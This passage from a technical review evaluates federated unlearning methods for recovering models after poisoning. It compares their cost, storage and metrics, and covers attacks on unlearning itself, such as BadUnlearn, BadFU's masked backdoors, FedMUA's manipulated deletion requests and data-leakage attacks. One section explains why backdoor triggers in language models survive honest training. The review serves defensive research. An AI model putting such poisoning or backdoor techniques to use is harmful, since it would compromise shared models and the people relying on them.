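In Cao and colleagues' tests, FedRecover saved the clients about 88% of their work. To recover a model trained for 200 rounds, the default schedule needs 42 rounds of real updates: 20 for the warm-up, 17 for periodic corrections and 5 for the final tuning. The clients should therefore have skipped 79% of the rounds, yet recovery took almost twice as long as retraining.

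FedRecover took longer than retraining because it moved work to the server. Retraining took about 2 seconds per round. If FedRecover's 42 real rounds took equally long, they account for 85 of its 790 seconds. The 158 estimated rounds would then have taken the other 705 seconds, or 4.5 seconds each, more than twice as long as the training rounds they replaced.

These times appear to come from a simulation, which leaves out slow connections. In a real system, the server must wait each round while the clients receive the model, train it and send their updates. If such a round takes x seconds, retraining takes 200x seconds and FedRecover takes 42x + 705, so FedRecover is faster when x is above 4.5. With rounds of one minute, retraining would take 3 hours and 20 minutes and FedRecover 54 minutes. FAUN would need just over 50 minutes, so most of its advantage over FedRecover would disappear.

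The server's part could probably be much faster too. Cao and colleagues' algorithm only multiplies a few stored vectors, so the number of operations per estimate should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, not with its square as they state. For a model with a million parameters, that would mean about 13 million operations instead of about 2 trillion.

In Zhao and colleagues' test, each estimate took about 0.3 seconds, far longer than 13 million operations need. Both loading the stored models and updates and unoptimised code may explain part of the difference. Romandini and colleagues note that FedRecover has no open-source code, so anyone comparing it with another method probably has to write their own version.

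### How far other timings agree

Jiang and colleagues measured the time per recovery round in their tests of Crab, where the original training lasted 40 rounds. Multiplying that time by the number of rounds gives an estimate of the total, which the table shows for MNIST as a percentage of retraining time. Zhao and colleagues' figures are for the Trim attack.

| Method | Zhao and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
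|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 31 | Not tested |
| Crab | 93 | 25 |
| FedEraser | 121 | 106 |
| FedRecover | 195 | 182 |

Both studies found that FedRecover took nearly twice as long as retraining and that FedEraser saved no time. Crab was four times as fast as retraining in its developers' test but barely faster in Zhao and colleagues'. Zhao and colleagues write that all three rival methods started from scratch, although Crab is supposed to restore a model from later in training. If they left out this step, they removed one of Crab's two ways of saving time. But Crab's times differed between the two attacks, which would be easier to explain if it had restored a different model for each.

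A simpler explanation for FedEraser's slow times is that Zhao's and Jiang's teams both seem to have tested a slower version than its developers recommend, though possibly a more accurate one. At its default settings, which skip every second round, FedEraser should be about four times as fast as retraining. In the test by Zhao's team, that would be roughly 100 seconds, less than FAUN needed. The team says it used the rivals' default settings, but also that FedEraser must run for as many rounds as the original training. Jiang's team ran it without skipping rounds.

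The length of the original training also affects which method looks efficient. The next table gives the number of rounds in which clients must compute updates under each method's default settings. The counts exclude FedRecover's additional requests for single updates and apply when Crab cannot roll back to a later model.

| Rounds in original training | FedRecover | FedEraser | Crab |
|---|---|---|---|
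| 40 | 26 | 20 | 24 |
| 200 | 42 | 100 | 120 |
| 2,000 | 222 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

FedEraser and Crab need a fixed share of all training rounds, whereas the share FedRecover needs falls as training gets longer, so a test with 2,000 rounds favors FedRecover. FedEraser's rounds involve only half the usual local training, but its clients still do more work than FedRecover's in the two longer training runs.

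### Would 50 rounds of retraining have been enough?

Zhao and colleagues stopped FAUN after 50 rounds but ran retraining for all 200. They argue that this might put FAUN at a disadvantage because the other methods had more time to improve. This is true for accuracy, but the extra rounds make the other methods look slower than they needed to be if their models had stopped improving long before the end. Fifty rounds of retraining would have taken about 102 seconds, 22 seconds less than FAUN took. The paper does not report the retrained model's accuracy after 50 rounds.

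Other experiments suggest that the model in Zhao and colleagues' test was already very accurate after 50 rounds, or 250 passes over each client's data at five passes per round. Khan and colleagues' MNIST model reached 98% accuracy within 50 rounds when clients made several passes per round. Romandini and colleagues retrained a model on Fashion-MNIST, which is harder than MNIST, in 51 rounds with 14 honest clients and only one pass per round.

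Jiang and colleagues' retrained MNIST model reached only 93.3% accuracy after 40 rounds of five passes each, but its clients took much smaller training steps than Zhao and colleagues' clients. Their learning rate was half as high, and they didn't use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Zhao and colleagues' momentum setting of 0.9 makes steps in a steady direction up to ten times as long. Fifty rounds of retraining would therefore probably have matched FAUN's 96.3% accuracy in slightly less time.

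Shortened retraining may not be good enough on a harder task. *EASE* (2026) presents a federated unlearning method for models that match pictures with text, and compares it with retraining stopped after 25%, 50% and 75% of the rounds. The tests used CLIP-B/32, a widely used model of this kind, on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs. The method needed less communication than retraining for 25% of the rounds, yet its recall on the retained data (how often the correct match came first) was 19 to 25 percentage points higher. Its quality was close to that of retraining for 75% of the rounds. Retraining for 25% of the rounds also gave low recall on the data the model was supposed to forget, but only because the model had learned little by then.

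The test involved no poisoning, and an attack can make the existing model less worth keeping. On CIFAR-10, the Trim attack left Zhao and colleagues' model with an accuracy of 31%, so there was little to preserve. A backdoored model usually retains almost all its accuracy on ordinary inputs, so keeping it can save more work if the server can remove the backdoor.

Romandini and colleagues counted how many rounds FedUP and retraining each needed to restore the model in the same setting, which avoids the problem of a fixed number of rounds. Retraining took between 9.5 and 51 times as many rounds as FedUP. Neither they nor Zhao and colleagues tested both FedUP and FAUN, so these results do not show which of the two is better.

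Developers of unlearning methods ran all these comparisons themselves. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026), which also proposes its own method, compares six earlier ones, including NoT, with a retrained model and reports clear gaps for all six on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. Zhao, Yang and colleagues propose a common benchmark, OpenFederatedUnlearning, with a retrained model as the reference. To settle the question about FAUN, a benchmark would have to report the accuracy of every method, including retraining, after each round.

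### Storage on the server

Cao and colleagues' estimate of 100 TB for FedRecover with a million clients corresponds to 100 million updates of about 1 MB each. The general formula is

storage = clients · rounds per client · parameters · bytes per parameter

At the usual four bytes per parameter, one update for a model with a billion parameters takes up 4 GB. If 1,000 clients each take part in 100 rounds, the history takes up 400 TB, four times as much as in the earlier example, which had a thousand times as many clients. Reading it once at 1 GB per second would take 4.6 days. If the clients trained and sent only 1% of the parameters, the history would take up 4 TB.

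For the same billion-parameter model, FedEraser would need 200 TB of storage if it kept the updates from every second round, and Crab would need 168 TB because it keeps 42% of the updates. FAUN would need 40 TB for the last ten updates from each client. FedUP would need about 4 TB for the clients' models from the last round, as would a server that stores one running sum per client, as FedTrident does. NoT needs only the final model, which is 4 GB.

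Retraining needs no stored history, but Jiang and colleagues list it as using as much storage as FedRecover, which makes Crab appear to save storage compared with retraining. FAST needs both a complete history and clean data. According to Romandini and colleagues, the server subtracts the malicious contributions step by step for as long as accuracy improves, then trains the model on a small dataset of its own.

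Romandini and colleagues also measured storage in a test with ten clients, no attackers and a small network trained on CIFAR-10. FedEraser needed 54 MB, FedUP 2.7 MB and NoT 0.2 MB. FedUP restored the original accuracy of 56% in three recovery rounds and FedEraser did so in 20, while NoT reached only 50% after 20 rounds.

FedUP's storage advantage over FedEraser grows with the length of the original training. FedUP stores one round's record of ten client models and the global model, which takes up about 2.7 MB. FedEraser needed 20 times as much, which corresponds to 20 stored rounds, and would need 1,000 times as much if it had to store 1,000 rounds. More clients would increase the storage for both methods but hardly change the ratio.

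### Do the measures show that the attack is gone?

The ASR measures how well one known trigger still works. In Zhao and colleagues' MNIST test, this was a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom-right corner. An ASR of 0.5% means that the square no longer works, but it doesn't measure whether a second trigger that the researchers did not plant would work. Wu, Zhu and colleagues' test with four separate backdoors showed that this limitation can matter.

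Zhao, Yang and colleagues describe backdoors as a way of marking data. Researchers plant a trigger, remove the data that carry it and check whether the model still responds to it. This is a useful test of an unlearning method because the researchers know what the method should remove, unlike a server operator after a real attack.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage concentrated in one class. On a test set with ten equally large classes, a drop of 15 percentage points in one class's accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only 1.5 points, which is the gap between FAUN and retraining after the Trim attack. The damage may well be spread evenly, but only accuracy figures for each class would show whether it is.

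Membership inference measures whether a model has memorised data, not how much the poisoning damaged the model. Zhao and colleagues report its success rate only for the Trim attack, even though that attack does not depend on the malicious clients' data. They regard a rate near 50% as a sign of more complete unlearning.

| Method | Membership inference success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Retraining | 48.3 |
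| FAUN | 51.9 |
| Crab | 57.9 |
| FedRecover | 58.2 |
| FedEraser | 69.3 |

FedEraser's high rate is hard to explain by memorisation, because FedEraser starts from an untrained model and only honest clients train that model during recovery. The malicious clients can influence the recovered model only through the lengths of the honest clients' stored updates, which could hardly contain enough information to identify individual pictures. The rate may instead reflect how the researchers set up the inference attack, or a difference between their version of FedEraser and the published one.

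A low success rate for a membership inference attack, which guesses whether an example was in the training data, does not necessarily mean that recovery worked. Jiang and colleagues report a rate of 38% for Crab on MNIST as evidence that it did. But reversing the attack's answers would make it right 62% of the time. If half of the tested examples are training data, that is better than chance, so the attack would still reveal something about the removed data.

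Zhao, Yang and colleagues also list the distance between the unlearned and retrained models' parameters as a measure, with a smaller distance indicating better unlearning. This distance is hard to interpret for neural networks because two retraining runs can also produce models with very different parameters. Researchers would have to retrain several times and check whether the unlearned model falls within the normal variation between runs. Even then, a small difference in a few parameters could matter if they carry a backdoor.

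### Poisoning that unlearning fails to remove

Research on models trained in one place gives more reason for caution. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images that attackers had poisoned by either flipping labels or planting a backdoor. The tests assumed that the model's owner had identified all the poisoned data. The methods' success varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings. For example, a method called PGU preserved the model's accuracy when 2,500 images had flipped labels, but not when 5,000 did.

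Removing poison is even harder when the owner has found only part of it. *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that Pawelczyk and others pointed this out. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents an unlearning method for this case. Its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method, SSD.

These results do not transfer directly to federated learning. The owner of a centrally trained model has the poisoned examples and can calculate how each one affects the model. A federated server has only the clients' updates, and malicious clients may have made theirs without any data. The server therefore has less information about the cause of the damage, but it may have a record of what each client sent.

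The evidence applies most directly to FAUN, FedUP, NoT and subtraction, because these methods keep the poisoned model and try to remove the harmful part. FedRecover and FedEraser start from an untrained model, so a backdoor cannot simply carry over from the old parameters. They can still fail if errors in the estimates or the stored lengths misdirect the new model's training.

The federated tests also cover few kinds of attack. FedRecover, Crab, FAUN and FedUP were tested against direct manipulation of updates, wrong labels or fixed triggers, such as a white square or a rare word. *Delta-Influence* also considers Witches' Brew, an attack that poisons images but leaves their labels unchanged. Good results against a white-square trigger don't show that a method would remove this kind of attack.

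### Tests on language models

Evidence from text is limited to small tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested FAUN on AG News with FastText, a simple classifier that represents each word as a list of numbers. Wu, Zhu and colleagues tested subtraction and distillation on a pretrained language model that clients had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The tests of *EASE* used CLIP-B/32, which processes text only to match it with pictures. None of these tests involved a model that writes text.

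The FastText test shows one reason why backdoors in text models may be hard to remove. The trigger was a rare word that the attackers inserted into sentences. If honest clients' texts never contain this word, their gradients for its embedding (the numbers that represent the word in the model) are zero, so honest training leaves the embedding unchanged. Honest training can still weaken the backdoor by changing the part of the model that turns embeddings into an answer.

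A language model that writes text would also need different measures of the attack's success. An attacker could make it produce a harmful passage in many wordings, so counting how often it chooses one target class would not be enough. Storage would also be a problem, because a billion parameters is small for such a model.

### What each method requires

The table lists the requirements of the main methods. The last column gives the number of clients and the largest model or most demanding task in the main experiments.

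| Method | What the server must store | Rounds with clients during recovery | Clean data on the server | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Nothing | All | No | CIFAR-10 classifier, 512 clients |
| Rapid retraining | Nothing | Fewer than retraining | No | Portrait classifier, 10 clients |
| FedShard | Models of the client groups | All rounds of the affected groups | No | CIFAR-10 classifier, 512 clients |
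| FedRecover | All updates and global models | 222 instead of 2,000 | No | Small image network, 100 clients |
| FedEraser | Updates from every second round | Half, with half the local training | No | Small image network, 20 clients |
| Crab | About 42% of updates, and the global models of the selected rounds | At most 60% | Possibly, to select rounds | CIFAR-10 classifier, 20 clients |
| Subtraction and distillation | One running sum per client | None | Yes, without labels | Pretrained language model, 10 clients |
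| FedTrident | One running sum per client | Normal training continues | No | ResNet-18 and other networks, 100 clients |
| FAUN | Last ten updates per client | 50 instead of 200 | Yes | ResNet-18, 20 clients |
| FedUP | Client models from the last round and the global model before it | 1–4 | No | ResNet-18, 20 clients |
| NoT | Final model | 5–20 | No | Vision transformer, 10 clients |
| SCRUB-FL | Final model and averaged generator | None | 500 labelled examples | Traffic-sign classifier, 100 clients |
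| Fine-tuning on the server | Final model | None | About 1,000 labelled examples on MNIST | Small image network, 100 clients |

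## What if detection errs or the attacker targets the unlearning step?

Researchers usually test recovery methods under the assumption that the server has flagged every malicious client and no honest ones. Real detectors make two kinds of error, measured by the false negative rate, which is the share of malicious clients they miss, and the false positive rate, which is the share of honest clients they flag.

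### When the detector misses attackers

Cao and colleagues raised each of these rates from 0 to 50% on MNIST, after a Trim attack by 20 of 100 clients. The missed attackers kept attacking whenever the server asked them for an update. FedRecover's error almost matched that of retraining, except under FedAvg, where it was higher once the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers.

In this example, a false negative rate of 40% leaves only eight attackers among 88 clients. The table shows what would remain under different combinations of errors.

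| Attackers missed | Honest clients expelled | Clients remaining | Malicious share of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 88 | 9% |
| 50% | 0% | 90 | 11% |
| 30% | 30% | 62 | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 20% |

In Fang and colleagues' experiments, attacks began to do noticeable damage when roughly 10–15% of clients were malicious. If the detector misses half of the attackers, their remaining share only just reaches that range, so the median and the trimmed mean could still withstand the attack, while FedAvg offers no protection at any share. If the detector misclassifies half of the malicious clients and half of the benign ones, the attackers keep the 20% share they started with.

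Attackers that detection missed also have fewer chances to interfere with FedRecover than with retraining. By default, the server asks every client for an update in 222 of 2,000 rounds. A malicious client that behaved honestly during the original training can disturb the recovery only in those rounds and in any others where the server rejects its estimate of that client's update.

A client that attacked from the start has more influence, because the server also bases its estimates for that client on stored malicious updates. Those updates can also weaken abnormality fixing, because the server uses stored updates to set the threshold. If 9% of them are exaggerated updates from attackers, the threshold rises to include them.

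Matching retraining helps little if the missed attackers poison the retraining too. In the two-parameter example, suppose the detector removes one of the two honest clients and misses the attacker. Ten rounds of retraining then take the accuracy parameter *a* to −1.89 and the backdoor parameter *b* to 2.5. Both are worse than the poisoned model's values of −0.49 and 1.67, because two honest clients had offset the attacker's updates and now only one does. FedRecover with a perfect Hessian would reproduce this useless retrained model exactly.

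Cao and colleagues also tested attackers who escaped detection and scaled up their backdoor updates to make up for the expelled attackers. The error rose slightly, but the attack success rate (ASR) stayed low. The experiment used the trimmed mean, which limits the effect of scaling, so we can't infer from it what would happen under FedAvg.

An attacker can also cause detection errors on purpose. Khan and colleagues designed an attack on FLDetector in which the malicious updates are statistically close to honest ones, so the detector misses attackers and expels honest clients. On FEMNIST, the detector flagged no clients, so recovery would never have begun. FedRecover reached only 67% accuracy when detection missed 30% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 30% of honest ones. In a system with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, those rates would mean expelling 24 honest clients and 14 attackers.

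FedUP prunes the weights that differ between the honest and malicious clients' models. An attacker that detection misses counts as honest, so its model pulls the honest average towards the malicious one. If all the attackers send the same model, this shrinks every difference by the same factor, and the server still prunes the right weights. But the missed attacker then takes part in the recovery rounds and can reintroduce the backdoor.

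### When the server expels an honest client

Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover performed about as well as retraining even when the server had expelled half of the honest clients. But both methods lost the same clients' data, so the comparison does not measure how much that loss harmed the recovered models.

Romandini and colleagues tested such a mistake by using FedUP to remove one honest client from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 during a backdoor attack, then comparing the model before and after. Accuracy is in percent.

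| Clients (malicious) | Data | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after | Accuracy on expelled client's data before | Accuracy on expelled client's data after | Recovery rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (4) | IID | 76 | 76 | 99 | 86 | 2 |
| 20 (9) | IID | 75 | 74 | 98 | 83 | 3 |
| 10 (4) | Non-IID | 75 | 74 | 91 | 80 | 2 |
| 20 (9) | Non-IID | 75 | 73 | 87 | 82 | 5 |

Test accuracy returned to within two points of its earlier level in two to five rounds. The model also remained more accurate on the expelled client's data than on the test set. Romandini and colleagues consider this desirable because the data was valid. Their explanation is that an honest client's weights are close to the honest average, so pruning affects only the few that differ.

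That explanation is less reassuring for a client with rare data. If a hospital treats a disease that the other hospitals never see, the weights on which it deviates may be the ones used to recognise the disease. The remaining clients cannot restore this knowledge, however many rounds they train. If the disease accounts for 1% of the test cases, failing on all of them lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the recovery would still look successful in the table. Such a hospital is also more likely to be expelled, because its updates look unusual.

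The client counts in the test suggest that the attackers were still in the system after the removal, making up 4 of the 9 remaining clients in one case. The results therefore show that the model can still work after losing one honest client, but not that the backdoor was gone.

The server can easily readmit a client it expelled by mistake, and the model can relearn from that client's data. But if the server misses an attacker, it may have to repeat the whole recovery.

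### Attacks by clients that remain

Even a detector that correctly classifies every client's past behaviour cannot rule out a later attack. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* describes BadUnlearn, in which malicious clients behave honestly during the original training and attack only during recovery. This breaks the assumption that the remaining clients are honest. The attack works even if only the server can start unlearning.

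The attackers try to steer the recovered model back towards the poisoned one, not just make it inaccurate. In the main experiment, 20 of 100 clients carried out a Trim attack during training, and the server expelled all of them. Of the remaining 80 clients, 16 then attacked the recovery. The table gives the test error on MNIST in percent. UnlearnGuard-Dist and UnlearnGuard-Dir are two versions of the defence proposed in the same paper.

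| Model | FedAvg | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 23 | 41 | 20 |
| Retraining, no attack during recovery | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| FedRecover, no attack during recovery | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| FedRecover under BadUnlearn | 24 | 39 | 23 |
| UnlearnGuard-Dist under BadUnlearn | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| UnlearnGuard-Dir under BadUnlearn | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Under BadUnlearn, FedRecover produced a model about as bad as the poisoned one. An ordinary Trim attack during recovery did much less harm, with errors of 6% to 16%. BadUnlearn had little effect when nobody had attacked the original training, as expected of an attack that preserves the existing model.

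After a backdoor attack under FedAvg, the model recovered by FedRecover had an error of only 4% but an attack success rate of 98%. With the median and the trimmed mean, the attack success rate was 2% to 3%, but the backdoor had not worked in the original model either.

Even without knowing the aggregation rule or the honest clients' updates, the attackers caused errors of 22% to 38%. As the attackers' share of the clients rose from 5% to 50%, FedRecover's error rose from 12% to 89%. Two other unlearning methods, FATS and TFUA, ended with errors of 25% and 22%.

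The experiments do not include retraining under BadUnlearn. Retraining has no built-in protection, since dormant attackers can act in every round. FedEraser, Crab, FAUN, FedUP and NoT also depend on training by the remaining clients. A server that repairs the model using only its own clean data avoids this attack, because no client takes part.

### How UnlearnGuard filters updates

UnlearnGuard estimates clients' updates in the same way as FedRecover but checks each estimate against the client's own history. The clients compute exact updates in the first five rounds. After that, UnlearnGuard-Dist accepts an estimate ĝ if

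max ‖ĝ − ḡ(s)‖ ≤ max ‖ḡ(s) − ḡ(s′)‖

where ḡ(s) and ḡ(s′) are the client's stored updates, and s and s′ run over the current round and the five before it. The estimate may not be further from any stored update than the stored updates are from one another. If a client's stored values for one parameter range from 1.0 to 1.6, the limit is 0.6. The server would accept an estimate of 1.5 but reject 2.0 and ask the client for an exact update.

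The filter therefore checks the server's estimates, not the updates malicious clients send. UnlearnGuard's protection seems to come mainly from asking clients for updates less often, since it has no periodic correction or final tuning. A dormant attacker's stored updates are benign, so estimates based on them should be harmless.

After an attack, however, a correct estimate can be far from the stored updates. In the two-parameter example, the stored honest gradients for *a* in rounds 1 to 6 range from −1 to −1.43, because they were counteracting the attacker's updates. The correct gradient in round 6 of the recovery is −0.03. UnlearnGuard-Dist would reject this and every later correct estimate, so the clients would have to compute every update, as in retraining. The experimental results include error and ASR but not how much work the method saves the clients.

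UnlearnGuard-Dir compares directions instead of distances, using the same cosine similarity as Crab:

max cos(ĝ, ḡ(s)) ≤ max cos(ḡ(s), ḡ(s′))

As printed, the condition never rejects an estimate, because s and s′ may be the same round, which makes the right-hand side 1, the highest possible value. Excluding that case would not help much, because the inequality would then reject estimates that are too similar to the history and accept ones that point the opposite way. After accepting an estimate, the server rescales it to the median length of the client's recent updates. If an attack inflated those updates, the rescaled estimate can be too long as well, as in FedEraser.

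If the experiments used the condition as printed, the clients sent updates only in the first five rounds. That could explain why UnlearnGuard-Dir resisted BadUnlearn better than UnlearnGuard-Dist. UnlearnGuard-Dir also did better against an attacker who knew the filter, with errors of 5% to 8% compared with 6% to 16% for UnlearnGuard-Dist. All these results are for MNIST, where crude estimates may be good enough.

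The paper describes UnlearnGuard as provably robust, but its theorem gives the same bound on the distance from a retrained model as FedRecover's, under much the same assumptions. One is that the server has detected all malicious clients. The proof also treats every exact update as the client's true gradient, which does not hold when a client sends false updates during recovery, so the guarantee does not cover BadUnlearn.

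### Triggering recovery again and again

Attackers can also exploit the time and computation that recovery requires. If malicious clients deliberately get caught one after another, each detection starts a new recovery, and the model never stabilizes. Romandini and colleagues describe this as a denial-of-service attack. Such an attack violates the assumption that the server rarely needs to unlearn anything.

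FedUP limits how often unlearning can happen. Only the server can start it, and it must wait a minimum number of training rounds between unlearning steps; Romandini and colleagues suggest ten. The server collects any detections made in the meantime and removes all those clients' influence in one step. If 20 attackers get themselves detected in 20 successive rounds, the server prunes the model about three times instead of 20.

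Ten rounds is a reasonable interval for FedUP, which usually recovers in one to four. A method that takes hundreds of rounds would need a much longer interval to leave any time for normal training. Until the next unlearning step, the model keeps the newly detected attackers' influence. The server can still exclude those clients from training immediately, as long as it keeps the models FedUP needs for pruning.

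How often the attacker can trigger unlearning depends on how many clients it can sacrifice. If it can keep registering fake clients, the attack can go on indefinitely. A rate limit then prevents constant disruption but does not stop the attack.

### Deletion requests that activate a backdoor

Some systems also let clients request deletion of their data, for example to comply with privacy law. This allows attacks that are impossible when only the server can start unlearning.

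*Badfu* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a malicious client trains on one set of examples that teaches the model a backdoor and another that masks it. The model behaves almost normally until the client asks the server to delete the masking examples. The attack breaks the assumption that the data left after a deletion is harmless.

The tests used five clients, one of them malicious, and non-IID data. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

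| Dataset and network | Before the request | After retraining | After FedEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 24.1 | 97.0 | 90.4 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 19.9 | 92.0 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.6 | 99.3 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 11.3 | 91.0 | 49.2 |

Retraining from scratch activated the backdoor more reliably than FedEraser because it removed the masking examples completely. Even when the server retrains correctly, the remaining data still contains the backdoor examples. A certificate of perfect deletion would not help either, since unlearning with SIFU raised the attack success rate from 14.7% to 85.6%.

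Robust aggregation made the attack harder to detect. With the median or the trimmed mean, the attack success rate was between 1% and 7% before the deletion request and between 77% and 96% afterwards. Neural Cleanse did not flag the poisoned model but did flag a harmless class in a clean one. Deletion requests from honest clients did not activate the backdoor.

The server could defend against this by removing a client's entire contribution whenever that client requests a deletion, which would remove both sets of examples unless colluding clients had split them. Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker holds most examples of the target class, which is more plausible with five hospitals than with thousands of phones. They expect the attack to be harder in large systems, where each client takes part less often.

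### Deletion requests aimed at one person

The attack in *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses deletion requests to change the model's prediction for a chosen person. In the paper's example, competing banks train a credit-rating model together, and one bank submits manipulated deletion requests that make the model give a low rating to another bank's creditworthy customer.

The attack breaks the assumption that a deletion request describes data the model was trained on. The malicious client alters the request so that the model forgets more than the client contributed, including information that helped the model classify the target correctly. The server cannot easily check the request because the server never sees the data.

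The tests used the unlearning methods FedEraser and KNOT, with two malicious clients and a malicious-request ratio of 0.3%. Here, the attack success rate is the share of targets that the model misclassifies after unlearning, with no trigger involved. The averages are in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary unlearning, IID | FedMUA, IID | FedMUA, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 7.5 | 91.2 | 70.0 |
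| MNIST | 0.6 | 83.7 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.4 | 92.5 | 84.0 |

Average accuracy on the whole test set changed by less than one percentage point, so the attack would be hard to notice. Robust aggregation made little difference. With FedEraser on IID CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 95% under FedAvg and the trimmed mean, 90% under Krum and 85% under the median.

Chen and colleagues noticed that malicious clients sent larger gradients than honest ones in the early rounds of unlearning, so their defence multiplies unusually large gradients by a factor such as 0.1 or 0.5. *FedMUA* describes the cutoff as the upper quartile, which, taken literally, would penalise about a quarter of the clients in every round even if nobody was attacking. A higher cutoff would spare more honest clients, but those with unusual data could still lose influence.

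According to *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026), Huang and others showed that an attacker can also destroy a model's overall accuracy by asking it to unlearn examples it was never trained on. Checking that the examples were in the training data would prevent this attack but not BadFU, whose masking examples were used in training.

### What stored updates reveal

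A stored history exposes clients' updates to anyone who breaks into the server after training. Cao and colleagues point out that the history adds no risk if the intruder controls the server from the start of training, because the intruder then sees every update as it arrives.

Romandini and colleagues warn that an intruder could use stored updates to reconstruct clients' private data. FedUP lowers this risk by keeping only one model from each client. *PDLRecover* objects that the server itself may also try to infer private data from stored updates, and it raises this objection against both FedRecover and a later method that stores only selected updates.

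Unlearning also leaks information because it produces two versions of a model that differ mainly in the removed data. *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes an attack in which the server subtracts the updates a client sends after unlearning from those it sent before. The difference approximates the gradient of the deleted data, and the server searches for data that would produce that gradient. The approximation is imperfect, but the attack can reveal features of the deleted examples.

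Checking that unlearning worked can cause the same problem. *Verifiably Forgotten?* (2025) considers an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the data. The auditor trains a network on other images to reconstruct images from gradient differences, then applies it to the differences that verification reveals.

Other clients may also learn about the deleted data. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* describes how a participating client can infer what the server holds and use it to recover combined statistics of that data. It also cites a proof by Cohen and others that, for certain tasks, exact unlearning can let an adversary who controls a few data points reconstruct almost the entire dataset through deletion requests.

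*Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage* (Sheng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a client could use such a leak for sabotage. Unlearning interrupts training and creates extra work for everyone, so a remaining client may resent another client's departure. The resentful client first infers which data the departing client removed and generates an imitation of it. It can then use the imitation to keep the model from forgetting the removed data or to make the model perform worse on that data.

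Sheng and colleagues studied clients that leave by choice, but expelling a client also changes the shared model in a way the other clients can observe. A malicious client may have no private data to protect. But if a detector wrongly flags a hospital, the hospital could lose its place in the training and have its patients' data exposed.
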